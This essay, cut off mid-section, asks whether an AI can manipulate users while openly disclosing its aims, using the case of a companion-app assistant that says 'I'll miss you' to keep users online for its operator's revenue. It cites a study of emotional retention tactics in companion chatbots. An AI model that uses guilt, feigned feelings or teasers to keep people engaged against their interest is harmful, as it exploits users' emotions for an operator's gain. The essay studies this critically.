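# Can an AI manipulate users while being fully transparent about what it does?

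## The claim under test, and what transparency and manipulation mean

Manipulation is influence by means other than force, threats or honestly given reasons. Philosophers dispute what else manipulation requires, and one popular answer is that the manipulator must hide something. If that answer is right, an artificial intelligence (AI) cannot be manipulating its users when it openly tells them what it is, what it aims to get from them and how it plans to get it. Many people find this conclusion obvious, and it allows that the AI may have other faults.

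A companion app, which offers users an artificial friend or partner to talk to, makes a good test. A user types that it is time for bed. The assistant replies, "I am an AI. My operator earns more if you stay. I will now say I'll miss you, because that makes people stay." It then says, "I'll miss you," and the user stays for another half hour.

Without the warning, this would be an ordinary exchange. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, collected 200 replies to farewell messages from each of six companion apps. In five of the apps, 37.4% of the replies used an emotional tactic to keep the user from leaving; the sixth, a wellness app, produced none. About a fifth of the manipulative replies implied, as "I'll miss you" does, that the user's leaving would hurt the chatbot. The researchers then had 1,161 adults chat with a companion bot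 for fifteen minutes and say goodbye. On average, people stayed for 16 seconds after a neutral farewell, 42 seconds after "I exist solely for you, remember? Please don't leave, I need you!" and 98 seconds after a teaser about one more thing the bot wanted to say. Curiosity and anger accounted for some of the effect. Guilt did not, though people may feel little guilt after a single short chat with an unfamiliar bot. None of these bots announced its tactic, and the example adds an announcement to test what difference it makes.

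AI researchers often define manipulation as hidden, which rules out transparent manipulation by definition. Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, define AI manipulation as covert steering towards an objective hidden from the user. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) contrasts manipulation, the covert pursuit of an undisclosed objective, with persuasion, the open advocacy of a position that the recipient can judge on its merits. The companion app fits neither definition, because the assistant is open about its objective but "I'll miss you" is hardly a position the user can judge on its merits.

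Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company's chatbot Claude should behave, contains a more careful rule. If Claude is influencing someone in a way it would not be comfortable sharing, that is a "red flag for manipulation". The rule does not imply that influence is free of manipulation whenever it is disclosed, and the companion app casts doubt on that inference.

### Between persuasion and coercion

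*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) places manipulation somewhere between rational persuasion and coercion. In the paper's account, rational persuasion offers people reasons they can evaluate, while coercion restricts their options until the only rational choice left is the one the coercer intends.

A doctor who wants a patient to take a drug can persuade, manipulate or coerce him. She persuades him if she explains what the drug does and what will probably happen without it, and coerces him if she threatens to throw him out of the hospital unless he takes it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) quotes an example of manipulation from Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King's 1986 book on informed consent. The doctor makes it clear that she will be upset if the patient refuses, and he takes the drug to stay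 on good terms with her, though he is unconvinced. He could have refused, but it would have been awkward.

The companion app could also give the user a reason to stay, such as "You told me that talking before bed helps you sleep," which the user can weigh if it is true. Or it could make a threat, such as "Close the app and I will delete our conversations." "I'll miss you" is harder to classify, because from a human friend it may be a good reason to stay a little longer. Emotional appeals can be honest persuasion, and Anthropic counts them as legitimate when they are accurate and relevant. The assistant's "I'll miss you" falls outside honest persuasion because the assistant, by its own account, says it to keep people in the app and gives no assurance that it will miss them.

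An influence that falls between persuasion and coercion is not necessarily manipulation. People dress up for job interviews, for example, which tells an employer very little about how they will dress at work, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that it would be odd to call this manipulation. In *Online manipulation*, Jongepier and Klenk (2022) call the task of distinguishing manipulation from similar forms of influence the demarcation problem. They warn that defining manipulation only by what it is not does little to solve the problem, since philosophers do not understand persuasion and coercion very well either. An account of manipulation therefore has to add some positive feature, and whether an open influence can be manipulative depends on which feature it adds.

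### Four things an AI can disclose

"Transparency" is as loose a word as "manipulation". The assistant's short speech combines several kinds of information, and it could have given any of them alone.

*Identity disclosure* tells users that they are dealing with an AI. "I am an AI" does this, and European law makes it a duty, with a start date of 2 August 2026 according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission opens consultation on draft guidelines for AI transparency obligations*. By itself it leaves a good deal untouched. The participants in the farewell experiment knew from the start that they would be talking to an AI companion, and the clinging messages held them all the same. (The experiment had no group who took the bot for a person, so it cannot show whether the label weakened the effect.)

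*Purpose disclosure* tells users what the system is trying to get them to think or do, and on whose behalf. An example is "My operator earns more if you stay." An app could show that sentence on every screen and still let users believe a human employee was typing the replies.

*Tactic disclosure* means telling users, at the time, which method an AI is using to influence them. The assistant does this when it announces that it will say "I'll miss you" because those words make people stay. It could announce this without mentioning the money, and a trusting user might then think the app was keeping her there for her own good.

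An *explanation of the system*, usually called explainability, is an account of the factors that produced the AI's output. The example contains none. "Because that makes people stay" gives the purpose of the sentence but not how the machine came to produce it. To explain that, the assistant would have to add something like "My operator trained me on old conversations and rewarded the replies after which people kept typing, and your message looked like a goodbye." An explanation can also stand alone. A note reading "This reply reflects your last ten messages and the time of day" might be correct, but the user wouldn't learn from it who profits or what the reply is meant to do to her. She could even take it for a note on a human agent's script.

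*Full transparency* means that the AI makes all four disclosures at the time and the user understands them. The assistant as first quoted makes only three, and adding the sentence about its training supplies the fourth.

Offering users information is easier than getting them to read it, as Smith and colleagues found while designing DISARM, an interface that flags a chatbot's tactics and hidden incentives during a conversation. Their prototype included a panel beside the chat that listed every tactic and incentive detected so far, with definitions and excerpts. The twelve people who tried it rarely used the panel and found the amount of information overwhelming. They paid much more attention to small tags under the suspect messages. All twelve had or were studying for a university degree, so there is little reason to think that a broader public would have read more of the panel.

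A person may read a disclosure and still not have it in mind when it matters. Jongepier and Klenk suggest that someone enthralled by a first date may know in a "cognitive" sense that her date is manipulating her, yet fail to know it in another sense. A user who read about the operator's earnings when she installed a companion app may be in the same position months later, when the app displays "I'll miss you".

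"Understood" should set a modest standard. The user understands if, at the moment of choosing, she could say correctly what she is dealing with, what it is doing to her, for whose benefit, and roughly how it came to do so. Whether she then stays is a separate matter. If understanding required her to remain unmoved, full transparency would defeat every tactic by definition, and no experiment could show otherwise.

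### Three claims that are easy to confuse

The claim that an open AI cannot manipulate can mean three things. The *conceptual claim* is that fully transparent influence is by definition not manipulation. The *causal claim* is that full transparency takes away the power of manipulative methods. Often the speaker wants to reassure people and means the *moral claim*, that full transparency makes an influence acceptable. Thinking about cases and how people use the word "manipulation" helps assess the first claim, experiments help assess the second, and ethical argument helps assess the third. A person can consistently accept any one of these claims and reject the others.

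Suppose the conceptual claim is true, but "I'll miss you" keeps the user in the app exactly as long with the warning as without it. The assistant has not manipulated her, because the word does not apply. The causal claim is still false, because she has lost the same half hour for the same reason. Now suppose that a guilt trip counts as manipulation even when the guilt-tripper announces it, but that users who hear the announcement always laugh and log off. Then the conceptual claim is false and the causal claim is true, because the assistant's attempts to manipulate people always fail once it announces them.

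The moral claim is separate from both. Coercion shows most clearly that influence can be open and still unacceptable. Susser and colleagues class it with persuasion as a forthright form of influence, yet regard it as almost always unacceptable. A robber, for example, is usually clear about his purpose and method. An open appeal to a lonely person's fear of abandonment might likewise not count as manipulation but be wrong on other grounds. A warning that made the appeal completely ineffective would not obviously excuse it either, since trying to exploit someone can be an insult even when it has no chance of working.

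The moral claim could also be true even if the conceptual and causal claims are both false. Few philosophers hold that manipulation is wrong by definition, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions drama that plays on its audience's emotions as a plausible case of manipulation with nothing wrong in it. Theatregoers know that the playwright is trying to move them, and they still cry. The moral claim would be true if all fully transparent influence were like this.

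Much of the confusion about transparent AI comes from conflating these claims, usually by inferring the moral one from the conceptual one. Smith and colleagues avoid a different mistake, which is to infer an empirical claim from a definition. Their definition implies that a chatbot with no hidden objective is not manipulating anyone, but no definition could tell them whether exposing a chatbot's tactics and incentives reduces its influence on people's beliefs, so they ran an experiment to find out.

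### Trying and succeeding

The verb "manipulate" covers both an attempt and an achievement. An assistant tries to manipulate a user when it employs a manipulative method on her. It succeeds only if the method works, and works because of whatever makes it manipulative. (Philosophers disagree over whether a system without intentions can manipulate in the full sense, but the companion app's operator at least has some.)

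We cannot tell whether the assistant succeeded just from the fact that the user stayed. She may have remembered something she wanted to tell it, or its candour may have amused her. De Freitas and colleagues read 250 of the conversations in which people wrote back after a manipulative farewell, and in 75.4% of them the person repeated that they were leaving. Many were just being polite. The tactic worked in all 250 conversations if success is measured by messages sent, which is what an operator would look at, but for the time being it had mostly failed to change people's minds about leaving.

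The distinction between attempted and successful manipulation matters for the claims about openness. The causal claim concerns only success, so a warning that made every user immune would establish it without settling whether the attempt was manipulative. Susser and colleagues use the same distinction to defend the view that manipulation is hidden. They suspect that someone who openly tempts or guilts another person has usually tried to hide the strategy and failed, and so, strictly speaking, has not manipulated anyone. That reply is hard to apply to the companion app, which did not try to hide its strategy.

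Four views of manipulation describe such an assistant differently. According to the hidden-influence view, manipulation must be concealed from the person it works on. A rival view holds that guilt, flattery and pressure can manipulate people who fully see what is happening. Other philosophers define manipulation by the damage it does to a person's reasoning, whether or not she notices it. On Michael Klenk's indifference view, a manipulator is someone who does not care whether their method reveals reasons to the person they influence.

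## The view that manipulation must be hidden

People who find out that someone has manipulated them tend to feel played. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Online Manipulation: Hidden Influences in a Digital World*, treat that feeling as a clue to what manipulation is. Someone who acts at gunpoint feels used but can say what she did and why, whereas someone who has been manipulated learns afterwards that she did not understand her own decision while she was making it. Theirs is the best-known version of the hidden-influence view, which holds that manipulation requires this kind of ignorance.

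### Why awareness matters

People can influence someone's decision by changing that person's options or how they understand them. Susser and colleagues imagine a car dealership manager who wants her sales team to stay late during the summer. She can argue that they will earn more commission because customers stay out longer on light evenings, offer overtime pay, or threaten to fire anyone who leaves early. Even the threat works through the team's own judgement, since they have to understand it for it to have any effect, and a few brave people defy far worse threats. A manipulator instead interferes with that judgement.

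On this view, whether influence is manipulative depends on the target's awareness of it, not on his rationality. Susser and colleagues illustrate this with two cases. In the first, a man loves martinis but should not drink. His friends would feel like drunks if they drank without him, so they tempt him with the finest martinis. He knows what they are doing, struggles and gives in. In the second, his friends want him to stay sober. They know he worries about his weight, so they post articles about the calories in alcohol where he will probably see them. He reads them and decides not to drink, without suspecting a plan. According to Susser and colleagues, only the friends who posted the articles manipulated him, even though they steered him towards the decision he himself thinks better. He did not know about their plan, so he could not treat it as one more fact about his situation and weigh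 it, resent it or guard against it, as he could when his friends tempted him with martinis.

The best case for the conceptual claim that manipulation must be hidden is that a decision, though always influenced by something, can still be a person's own if she is able to take the influences into account. Once she knows that someone is trying to get her to do something, that knowledge becomes part of her deliberation. The warning need not weaken the temptation, but on this view, if she gives in after hearing it, she has made her own choice.

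### How much people have to know

Susser and colleagues define "hidden" slightly differently in their two 2019 papers. In the shorter one, which introduced the contrast between persuasion and coercion used earlier, an influence is hidden if people are not conscious of it *and* could not easily become conscious of it by trying to understand what was affecting them. In the longer one, an influence is hidden if people are unaware of it *or* if it thwarts their capacity to become aware.

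The difference matters for disclosures that nobody reads. Suppose a companion app lists its tactics in a panel that the user never opens, just as people who tried the DISARM interface neglected its panel. The tactics are not hidden under the "and" definition, because she could find them with one click, but they are hidden from her under the "or" definition. Full transparency requires the user to understand the tactics, so an unread panel does not qualify under either definition.

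Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar, doubts that anyone can define hiddenness. If a government puts graphic health warnings on cigarette packs, must it also explain the psychology that makes them effective? Susser and colleagues think not, because smokers can tell roughly why the pictures are there and that they work by informing people and provoking fear and disgust. An influence is hidden when such ordinary assumptions are wrong. If the alcohol lobby had bribed officials to print the warnings, hoping to turn smokers into drinkers, the public would rightly feel manipulated. An AI would therefore have to tell people roughly how it is influencing them and on whose behalf, but it would not have to explain the underlying psychology or machine learning.

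Sunstein also worked with the economist Richard Thaler on nudges, which are changes in how a choice is presented that steer people without removing options or altering costs much. On the hidden-influence view, whether a nudge is manipulative depends on whether people can see what it is for. Nutrition labels are not manipulative, because shoppers know why they are there, but putting healthy food at eye level in a cafeteria plausibly is, because it works on diners who do not notice the arrangement. Minnesota once truthfully told its citizens that 90% of them paid their taxes, in order to shame the rest into paying. Susser and colleagues say that this may have been manipulative too, depending on whether the state hid its purpose. They regard hiddenness as the only strictly necessary feature of manipulation, though other features, such as exploiting a weakness or tailoring the influence to one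 person, make it more effective and more worrying.

They treat deception as a special case of manipulation. If the manager of the dealership held a convincing fake gun to her team's heads, the team would know that she was pressuring them but would be wrong about how, because they would think they had no choice. So a person can know about an influence and still be manipulated by it if they have a false belief about how it works.

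### What exactly is hidden

Philosophers who think manipulators hide something disagree about what is hidden, so a disclosure that rules out manipulation on one account may not rule it out on another.

Ware's *The Concept of Manipulation* (1981) gave an early version of the view that manipulation must be hidden. Noggle's *Manipulation in Politics* (2021) lists Ware's four conditions: the manipulator changes the target's tastes, values, choices or reasons; he limits or structures the target's alternatives so that the target is more likely to choose as he wishes; the target does not know or understand how the manipulator is affecting his choices; and a moral agent in the manipulator's position would normally bear responsibility for the results. On this account, tactic disclosure would defeat manipulation if the target understood it, but purpose disclosure would not. A companion app could tell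 a user every night that its operator earns more when people stay, and then keep her there with a teaser whose effect on her she does not recognise.

Strudler (2005), in *Deception Unraveled*, adds that the influence must depend on the person's ignorance. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes him, it is enough for manipulation that someone changes a person's behaviour by a series of steps that works "only because the person is unaware" of it. Tactic disclosure again removes the ignorance, though users may also need an explanation of the system if some of the steps lie in the machine's training. But if "I'll miss you" keeps people in the conversation just as long when they know why the assistant is saying it, then its effect never depended on their ignorance, and it fails Strudler's condition even when nobody discloses the tactic. Because the condition is sufficient but not a full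 definition, an influence that fails it may still be manipulation for some other reason.

Robert Goodin's 1980 book *Manipulatory Politics*, as Noggle summarises it, defines manipulation as deceptive influence that goes against what the target would otherwise have wanted to do. Susser and colleagues drop the second condition, because they think a manipulator can interfere with how someone decides even if she would have made the same decision without him. On Goodin's account, disclosure defeats manipulation when it corrects the false belief. Telling a user that she is talking to an AI is enough if she thought it was a person, but if she thinks the app is keeping her up for her own good, she needs to know its purpose.

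Whether this account differs much from the others depends on what counts as deception. Klenk (2022), in *(Online) Manipulation: Sometimes Hidden, Always Careless*, argues that every hidden influence is deceptive in a broad sense, because hiding one's aims or methods already deceives people. Cohen (2023), in *Are All Deceptions Manipulative or All Manipulations Deceptive?*, disagrees, because hiding something from someone is different from making her believe something false. He also gives the example of a company that makes its tranquillisers blue because people associate blue with calm, which leads buyers to think the pills are stronger than a rival's orange ones. Cohen says the company has manipulated buyers without deceiving them, since a pill's colour is not an assertion. If he is right, the blue pills count as manipulation on Ware's account but not on Goodin's.

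Other philosophers think that manipulators hide their intentions. Bělohrad (2019), in *The Nature and Moral Status of Manipulation*, argues that manipulation essentially involves deception about what the manipulator intends. If she disclosed her purpose, she would no longer be manipulating, even if the target never learned her method. Bělohrad knows that people sometimes see through a manipulator and succumb anyway. In a passage that Cohen quotes, he answers that the test is whether the manipulator herself could be fully explicit about her intentions. Cohen replies with open-label placebos, dummy pills that doctors prescribe while telling patients what they are, and which evidently still help. The example shows that a method can work even when the person using it is completely candid, but not that the method is then manipulative. A patient who knowingly takes a placebo in the hope of feeling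 better does not seem to be a victim of manipulation.

Whitfield (2022), in *On the concept of political manipulation*, gives a stricter version, in which a manipulator uses methods that obscure his intentions and make them deniable. If a user guesses that her companion app is meant to keep her online, the operator can still reply that the assistant was only being friendly. The operator would lose that excuse only if it or the assistant disclosed the purpose. For Susser and colleagues, it would make no difference whether she worked out the purpose herself or the app told her.

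On any of these accounts, telling users that they are talking to an AI does very little to prevent manipulation, because it stops only manipulation that depends on their mistaking the AI for a person.

### The argument from demarcation

Klenk rejects the hidden-influence view but thinks one argument for it is especially strong. The argument concerns how to distinguish manipulation from both persuasion and coercion.

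Suppose a woman sees everything about an influence on her, including who is behind it, what they want and how it works. If she can resist it but goes along with it anyway, she has chosen knowingly. Her reason may be a poor one, but people often act on poor reasons without anyone manipulating them, and it is hard to say what is wrong with the influence. If she cannot resist it, she has no acceptable alternative, and taking away a person's acceptable alternatives is coercion. An influence that she sees completely is therefore either persuasion or coercion, so manipulation must involve something that she does not see.

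Susser and colleagues rely on this argument when they set aside the guilt trips and open temptations that other philosophers offer as counterexamples. The argument also explains why the view appeals to people with no special interest in secrecy. If manipulation doesn't have to be hidden, "manipulation" might just be a rude word for mild coercion or persuasion that one dislikes.

The argument is weakest where it moves from "she could have resisted" to "she was open to persuasion, and it worked". Susser and colleagues define persuasion as offering people arguments or incentives they can weigh. The friends with the martinis offer no argument, and the only incentive is the drink the man is trying to avoid. To count this as persuasion, the paper attributes a bad reason to him, roughly that one ought to have a thing one loves when it is right there. But he need not believe this, since people often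 give in to temptation while thinking they have no good reason to. His awareness may show that the choice was his, but not that his friends persuaded him.

The fact that a choice is someone's own is also not enough to rule out manipulation. Susser and colleagues accept that manipulators rarely take away all of a person's self-control, so the victim of a hidden influence also partly makes her own choice. They would answer that she does so without knowing what she is responding to. This is a real difference between hidden and open influence, but whether manipulation depends on it is the point in dispute. Someone who thinks that manipulation can be open will ask why this difference should settle the matter, since a person's weakness can also be exploited openly.

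The ability to resist also comes in degrees. A user who logs off on nine nights and gives in on the tenth was not helpless on the tenth, but the nightly appeal may have worn her down. If it did, it was more than persuasion, but it still was not coercion, because she had been able to refuse it nine times.

Anyone who believes in open manipulation still has to explain how it differs from persuading people badly and from forcing them. Klenk accepts this and proposes to distinguish manipulation by whether the influencer cares about revealing reasons.

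### The victim who finds out

Klenk's main objection to the hidden-influence view concerns a car salesman who appeals to a customer's pride to sell him a more expensive model, asking what the customer's colleagues will think when they see him in it. According to that view, the salesman manipulates the customer if the customer misses the trick but not if he spots it, even though the salesman does the same thing in both cases. Klenk thinks that whether an act is manipulative should depend on something about the manipulator, not on how alert the target is.

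He adds that, on this view, a customer who discovers the trick by luck makes the manipulation disappear. A customer who could have discovered it but didn't seems partly at fault for what happened to him. And if victims can end manipulation by noticing it, governments may find it easier to educate the public than to restrain manipulators.

Much of this is less convincing once we distinguish trying to manipulate from succeeding. If a host poisons a guest's drink and the guest accidentally knocks it over, the host hasn't poisoned anyone but has still done something wrong. Susser and colleagues think "manipulate" works like "deceive", which, unlike "lie", depends on what the listener comes to believe.

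The worry about blame is just as weak. A burglary may depend on an unlocked window, but the householder is not guilty of it. On policy, Susser and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion from the one Klenk fears. They argue that because people cannot see hidden influences, individuals cannot be left to fend them off, and that efforts should begin with the few powerful companies that control the tools.

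The objection does show that the view needs a separate account of attempted manipulation. The obvious reply is that an act is manipulative if it is an *attempt* at hidden influence, whether or not the target sees through it. Klenk grants that this would meet his objection, but he says that Susser and colleagues explicitly reject it. He is only partly right, because although they say that a manipulator has succeeded only if the target remains unaware, they also write that "it is the attempted covertness that is central to manipulation". Their longer paper is mostly about "manipulative practices", which can be manipulative even when they fail. Whitfield's definition already covers attempts. So the salesman's pitch can be manipulative even if the customer laughs at it.

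Klenk points out that this reply weakens one of the view's attractions, its ability to explain why so many people worry about manipulation online. People overlook many things online that nobody has tried to hide. Susser and colleagues themselves compare digital technology to a pair of glasses, which people look through and forget they are wearing. If manipulation requires an effort to hide, growth in unnoticed influence is not by itself evidence that manipulation is growing.

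The attempt version has a bigger drawback when applied to AI. Suppose a company trains a chatbot to keep people talking, and the chatbot settles on phrases that work because users do not realise how the phrases affect them. Nobody chose the phrases for their subtlety or set out to hide anything. Jongepier and Klenk report that most philosophers think manipulation requires intention of some sort. They cite Marcia Baron's observation that it would be odd to apologise for manipulating someone without realising it. A few philosophers, such as Kate Manne, allow for unwitting manipulation. A defender of the attempt version who sides with the majority has to say that the chatbot's influence is not manipulative, at least until the company notices the effect and keeps quiet about it.

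Susser and colleagues might avoid this problem, because they define manipulative practices as strategies that a reasonable person should expect to result in manipulation. A company can be guilty of ignoring what it should have expected even if it never tried to conceal anything. But they also insist that the hiddenness must be intentional, and it is not clear that this is compatible with their definition.

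### The verdict on the companion app

None of these difficulties helps show that the assistant is manipulative when it says, "I will now say I'll miss you, because that makes people stay." It neither hides its influence nor tries to. The closest case in Susser and colleagues is the ride-hailing company Uber, which sent drivers messages such as "you're $10 away from making $330!" when they tried to log off. The target was arbitrary, and the messages exploited people's fixation on goals. Susser and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the messages were not manipulative, because they were neither hidden nor significantly targeted at individuals. The assistant is more open than Uber, which did not tell its drivers why the messages worked.

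They add that the verdict on Uber could change if the company secretly timed its messages for days when a driver's bills were due. The same goes for the app. Its explanation, "Because that makes people stay", is true of people in general, but if the assistant chose the line because this user had written about being lonely on Sundays, the explanation omits the part that matters most to her. On the hidden-influence view, explaining the system usually makes no difference, but it could in a case like this.

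The user learns from the announcement why the assistant says "I'll miss you", but not whether it will. If she wrongly believes that it will suffer while she sleeps, she is in the same position as the sales team with the fake gun. She knows that she is being pressured but is wrong about what the pressure consists of. Susser and colleagues would probably call that manipulation, and so would Goodin, since the user had meant to go to bed. Tactic disclosure would then have to include the fact that the sentence is false.

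With those gaps filled, the user understands what the assistant is doing, how and for whom, and she stays for half an hour anyway. On the hidden-influence view, she has not been manipulated. She stayed for a bad reason, or because she enjoys hearing the words even when she knows what they are for. Susser and colleagues could still object to the app. They say there may be grounds other than manipulation for objecting to another of Uber's open tactics, which was to line up a driver's next ride before the current one had ended.

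## The view that guilt, flattery and pressure manipulate in the open

Some of the most familiar kinds of manipulation are easy to notice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's list of ten tactics that people might reasonably call manipulation includes guilt trips, peer pressure, constant nagging and letting someone know that you will sulk if you don't get your way. Noggle's *Manipulative Actions* (1996) counts tempting people and playing on their emotions as manipulation, as well as lying to them. If these tactics are manipulative even when the target sees through them, the conceptual claim is false, and an AI that announces a guilt trip may still be manipulating its user.

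### Seeing through it and giving in

Klenk discusses a case from the philosopher Anne Barnhill in which Janice has booked a holiday in New York that her father, Mike, thinks is too dangerous. Over a weekend together he keeps telling her that her parents will be "sick with fear" if she goes, knowing that this will make her feel extremely guilty. It does, and she cancels. Klenk thinks Janice would probably cancel even if Mike admitted what he was doing.

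The case is less clear than it looks, because Mike may mean what he says. A daughter can reasonably take her parents' fear into account, and if Mike only wanted her to know about it, he would be giving her an honest reason. He seems manipulative because he keeps repeating it long after she has understood. Cohen (2025) argues similarly in *An Elusive Concept* that a rebuke can be manipulative if it rubs in someone's guilt, even when that person ought to feel guilty.

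Cohen's earlier paper describes a guilt trip with no good reason behind it. When a daughter makes a trivial decision about her own life, her mother reminds her how hard it was to bring her up and asks how she can do this to her. The daughter sees through the appeal at once and knows the decision is none of her mother's business, but she reluctantly admits that the guilt trip works on her anyway.

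Moti Gorin describes a case of temptation, which Klenk also quotes. Two colleagues are competing for a promotion, and one of them is a recovering alcoholic. The other drinks in front of her, offers her drinks and describes the pleasures of being drunk, and he doesn't hide his reason. After a stressful event she takes a drink, then several more. She starts missing work, and he gets the promotion.

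This case is very close to the martini case, in which Susser et al. deny that the friends manipulate anyone. It is harder to deny that the colleague manipulates her, but perhaps only because he is trying to ruin her, which would be wrong whatever we called it. If he merely wanted someone to drink with, the two cases would be nearly the same, and some people who were sure he was a manipulator would start to hesitate. The mother's guilt trip is better evidence, because so little is at stake that disapproval of the outcome can't explain why we call it manipulation.

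Cohen adds cases in which the feelings are pleasant. Dan, who is too lazy to do a maths problem, tells John that he finds it a bit hard but that John could solve it quickly. John knows that he is vain about his ability and that Dan is exploiting this, but he solves the problem anyway. Delilah puts on a sexy robe whenever she wants Samson to tell her something he would rather keep secret. Samson knows why she does this, but he usually tells her.

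Klenk's example is Zaire, an expert in targeted advertising who has no plans to have children. As her thirtieth birthday approaches, she sees more and more adverts for baby products. She knows why she is seeing them and who profits, and she tries to ignore them, but she begins to have doubts. Klenk thinks the adverts manipulate her, and that seeing through them makes the manipulation worse.

Zaire's expertise is not quite the same as tactic disclosure, however, because she understands how targeting works in general but may be unable to tell which of her doubts come from the adverts and which she would have had at thirty anyway. Klenk anticipates the objection that such adverts affect people's feelings in ways they don't fully notice. He answers with a wartime story from Vladimir Krstić and Chantelle Saville, in which Japanese propagandists promise good treatment to African American soldiers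 who defect. The soldiers know that this is a trick, and the propagandists know that they know. But white soldiers may not realise that the black soldiers know, or may suspect one another of racism, and the distrust grows until the army withdraws the black units. The trick works without anyone believing the promise, but it would have failed if everyone had known what everyone else knew.

Klenk also appeals to the moral reaction of the philosopher Allen Wood, who writes about adverts that manipulate people without deceiving them and finds the lack of deception "more appalling than reassuring". Klenk argues that if manipulation had to be hidden, Wood would be confused about what the word means, and he does not seem to be. Susser and colleagues could reply that Wood is right to be appalled but has picked the wrong word. But they would have to say the same of everyone who calls a guilt trip manipulative,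 and they would need a strong argument for a definition that implies so many competent speakers misuse the word.

### Pressure and weakness

One objection to this view is that an influence a person sees completely must be either persuasion or coercion. To answer it, those who think manipulation can be open have to say what else such an influence could be.

Many of them say manipulation is pressure that falls short of coercion. Faden, Beauchamp and King, who gave the example of the doctor and the reluctant patient, hold that such in-between cases are manipulation. Joel Feinberg ranked ways of getting people to act by how much force they use, from physical compulsion through coercion, manipulation and persuasion to simple requests. Michael Kligman and Charles Culver, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also quotes, say manipulation begins when the influencer stops trying in good faith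 to convince someone and instead tries to engineer agreement by putting pressure on "manipulable features" of that person's motivation. In their view, it becomes coercion when the incentives are so strong that no one could reasonably expect a rational person to resist them. The user who logs off on nine nights and gives in on the tenth falls between these two limits.

Most of these philosophers think that pressure is one form of manipulation among others, so they can accept that hidden influence can manipulate too. Wood and Marcia Baron also discuss manipulative pressure. Baron traces manipulativeness to the manipulator's character. As Cohen quotes her, it reflects a failure to see other people as rational, or "an impatience over the nuisance of having to treat them as rational". A person can be openly impatient in this way.

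Pressure is common and need not be manipulative. A friend who says he will be hurt if you miss his wedding can put pressure on you without manipulating you, and so can a seller who has another buyer waiting. Joel Rudinow's 1978 paper, one of the first on manipulation, offers a narrower account. Rudinow first says that people manipulate by deception, by pressure or by playing on a supposed weakness. He then drops pressure from the list, because he thinks it is manipulative only when someone aims it at a supposed weakness that will leave the target unable to resist.

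This account fits most of the cases well. The mother plays on her daughter's readiness to feel guilty, Dan on John's vanity, and the colleague on an addiction. The account also explains why these manipulators can be open, since a weakness does not disappear when someone points it out. The alcoholic in Gorin's case already knows about her addiction. The word "supposed" makes the attempt depend on what the manipulator believes. The colleague would still have tried to manipulate the alcoholic even if she had turned out to be immune to temptation.

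Rudinow's account has more difficulty with another of Cohen's examples, which he takes from Barnhill. A couple are discussing whether to go camping and have agreed to decide without the children. The partner who is keen calls out, "Hey kids! Who wants to go on a camping trip?" The children cheer, and the other partner rightly concludes that it is now better to go than to disappoint them. It would be strange to call a parent's concern for his children a weakness. The keen partner has given him a real reason to go, but she did it by raising the children's hopes so that staying home would now disappoint them, and she had no business doing that. A pressure account handles this case better. So neither account seems to cover all open manipulation, and a philosopher who believes that manipulation can be open may need both.

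### Could the manipulator say it out loud?

Bělohrad's test in *The Nature and Moral Status of Manipulation* is whether the manipulator could state her intentions and still succeed, whatever the victim has guessed. Cohen asks why it should matter whether the manipulator reveals her intentions or the victim works them out. He also points out that the mother influences her daughter by acting hurt, so merely announcing that she could make her daughter feel guilty would do nothing to cause the guilt. That is true, but Bělohrad can ask what would happen if the mother acted hurt and also explained that she was doing it to get her way. Cohen concedes that this would normally make a guilt trip fail.

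Bělohrad's prediction is probably right more often than not for guilt, but it does not hold for every tactic. Cohen relies on open-label placebos as the counterexample, but nagging is a better one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a teenager who nags for a new phone and whose intention is fully transparent. She could say, "I want a new phone, and I am going to keep asking until you buy me one." This would disclose both her purpose and her tactic, and her parents might give in sooner because they would know what was coming. Delilah could probably also tell Samson what the robe was for without making it much less effective. Whether candour ruins a tactic depends on the tactic, so it seems a mistake to build the answer into a definition of manipulation.

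Bělohrad could reply that an influence people recognise but still cannot resist is really coercion. Cohen gives four reasons to reject this claim in the case of seduction. One is that we do not usually blame people for what others coerce them to do, so an adulterer could escape blame, for example in an alimony case, by showing that someone had openly seduced him. Another is that sex following an open seduction would be non-consensual, and so on the face of it rape, which is absurd.

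Cohen's third argument extends Rudinow's case of a wife who seduces her husband to keep him at home. The husband realises that she will do it again if he pretends he needs to go out. She sees through the pretence but decides that carrying on is still her best option. If open seduction were coercion, they would be coercing each other in an arrangement that both have chosen to continue. The last argument concerns drug companies that send attractive sales representatives to flatter doctors. The doctors know why the representatives are there, and Cohen infers that the method works because the companies keep paying for it. Yet it would be implausible to say that the flattery forced the doctors to prescribe anything.

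The arguments about blame and consent show that open seduction is not always coercion, but not that it is manipulation, because someone could still say that Samson simply chose to talk. The married couple end up closer to playing a game than to manipulating each other, since each knows what the other is doing and would rather go on. The doctors are a poor example of full transparency, because a doctor can know why a company sent its representative and still not know that the charm is working, if she believes that her prescriptions depend only on the evidence.

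The mother's guilt trip still counts as open manipulation after these objections. Her daughter understands it as it happens, sees no good reason to give in, and could refuse. To call it persuasion, we would have to invent a reason that the daughter rejects, and calling it coercion would excuse her for something she could easily have avoided. Gorin's temptation case also counts for anyone who would still call it manipulative without the sabotage, and nagging and the camping trip count as cases of pressure. The cases of John and Samson are more doubtful because each seems to like what is happening to him. Janice may have had a good reason to cancel, and Zaire and the army each lacked some of the relevant information. But one clear case is enough to refute the claim that manipulation must be hidden, unless there is a better reason than the demarcation argument for refusing to call it manipulation.

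### Flattery that nobody believes

The daughter who gives in is a fictional character in Cohen's story. Elaine Chan and Jaideep Sengupta, of the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, tested whether real people also respond to flattery they have seen through. They showed participants a leaflet for a new department store that praised the reader's sense of fashion. According to Scientific American's *Flattery Will Get You Far*, participants overwhelmingly recognised this as flattery meant to sell them clothes.

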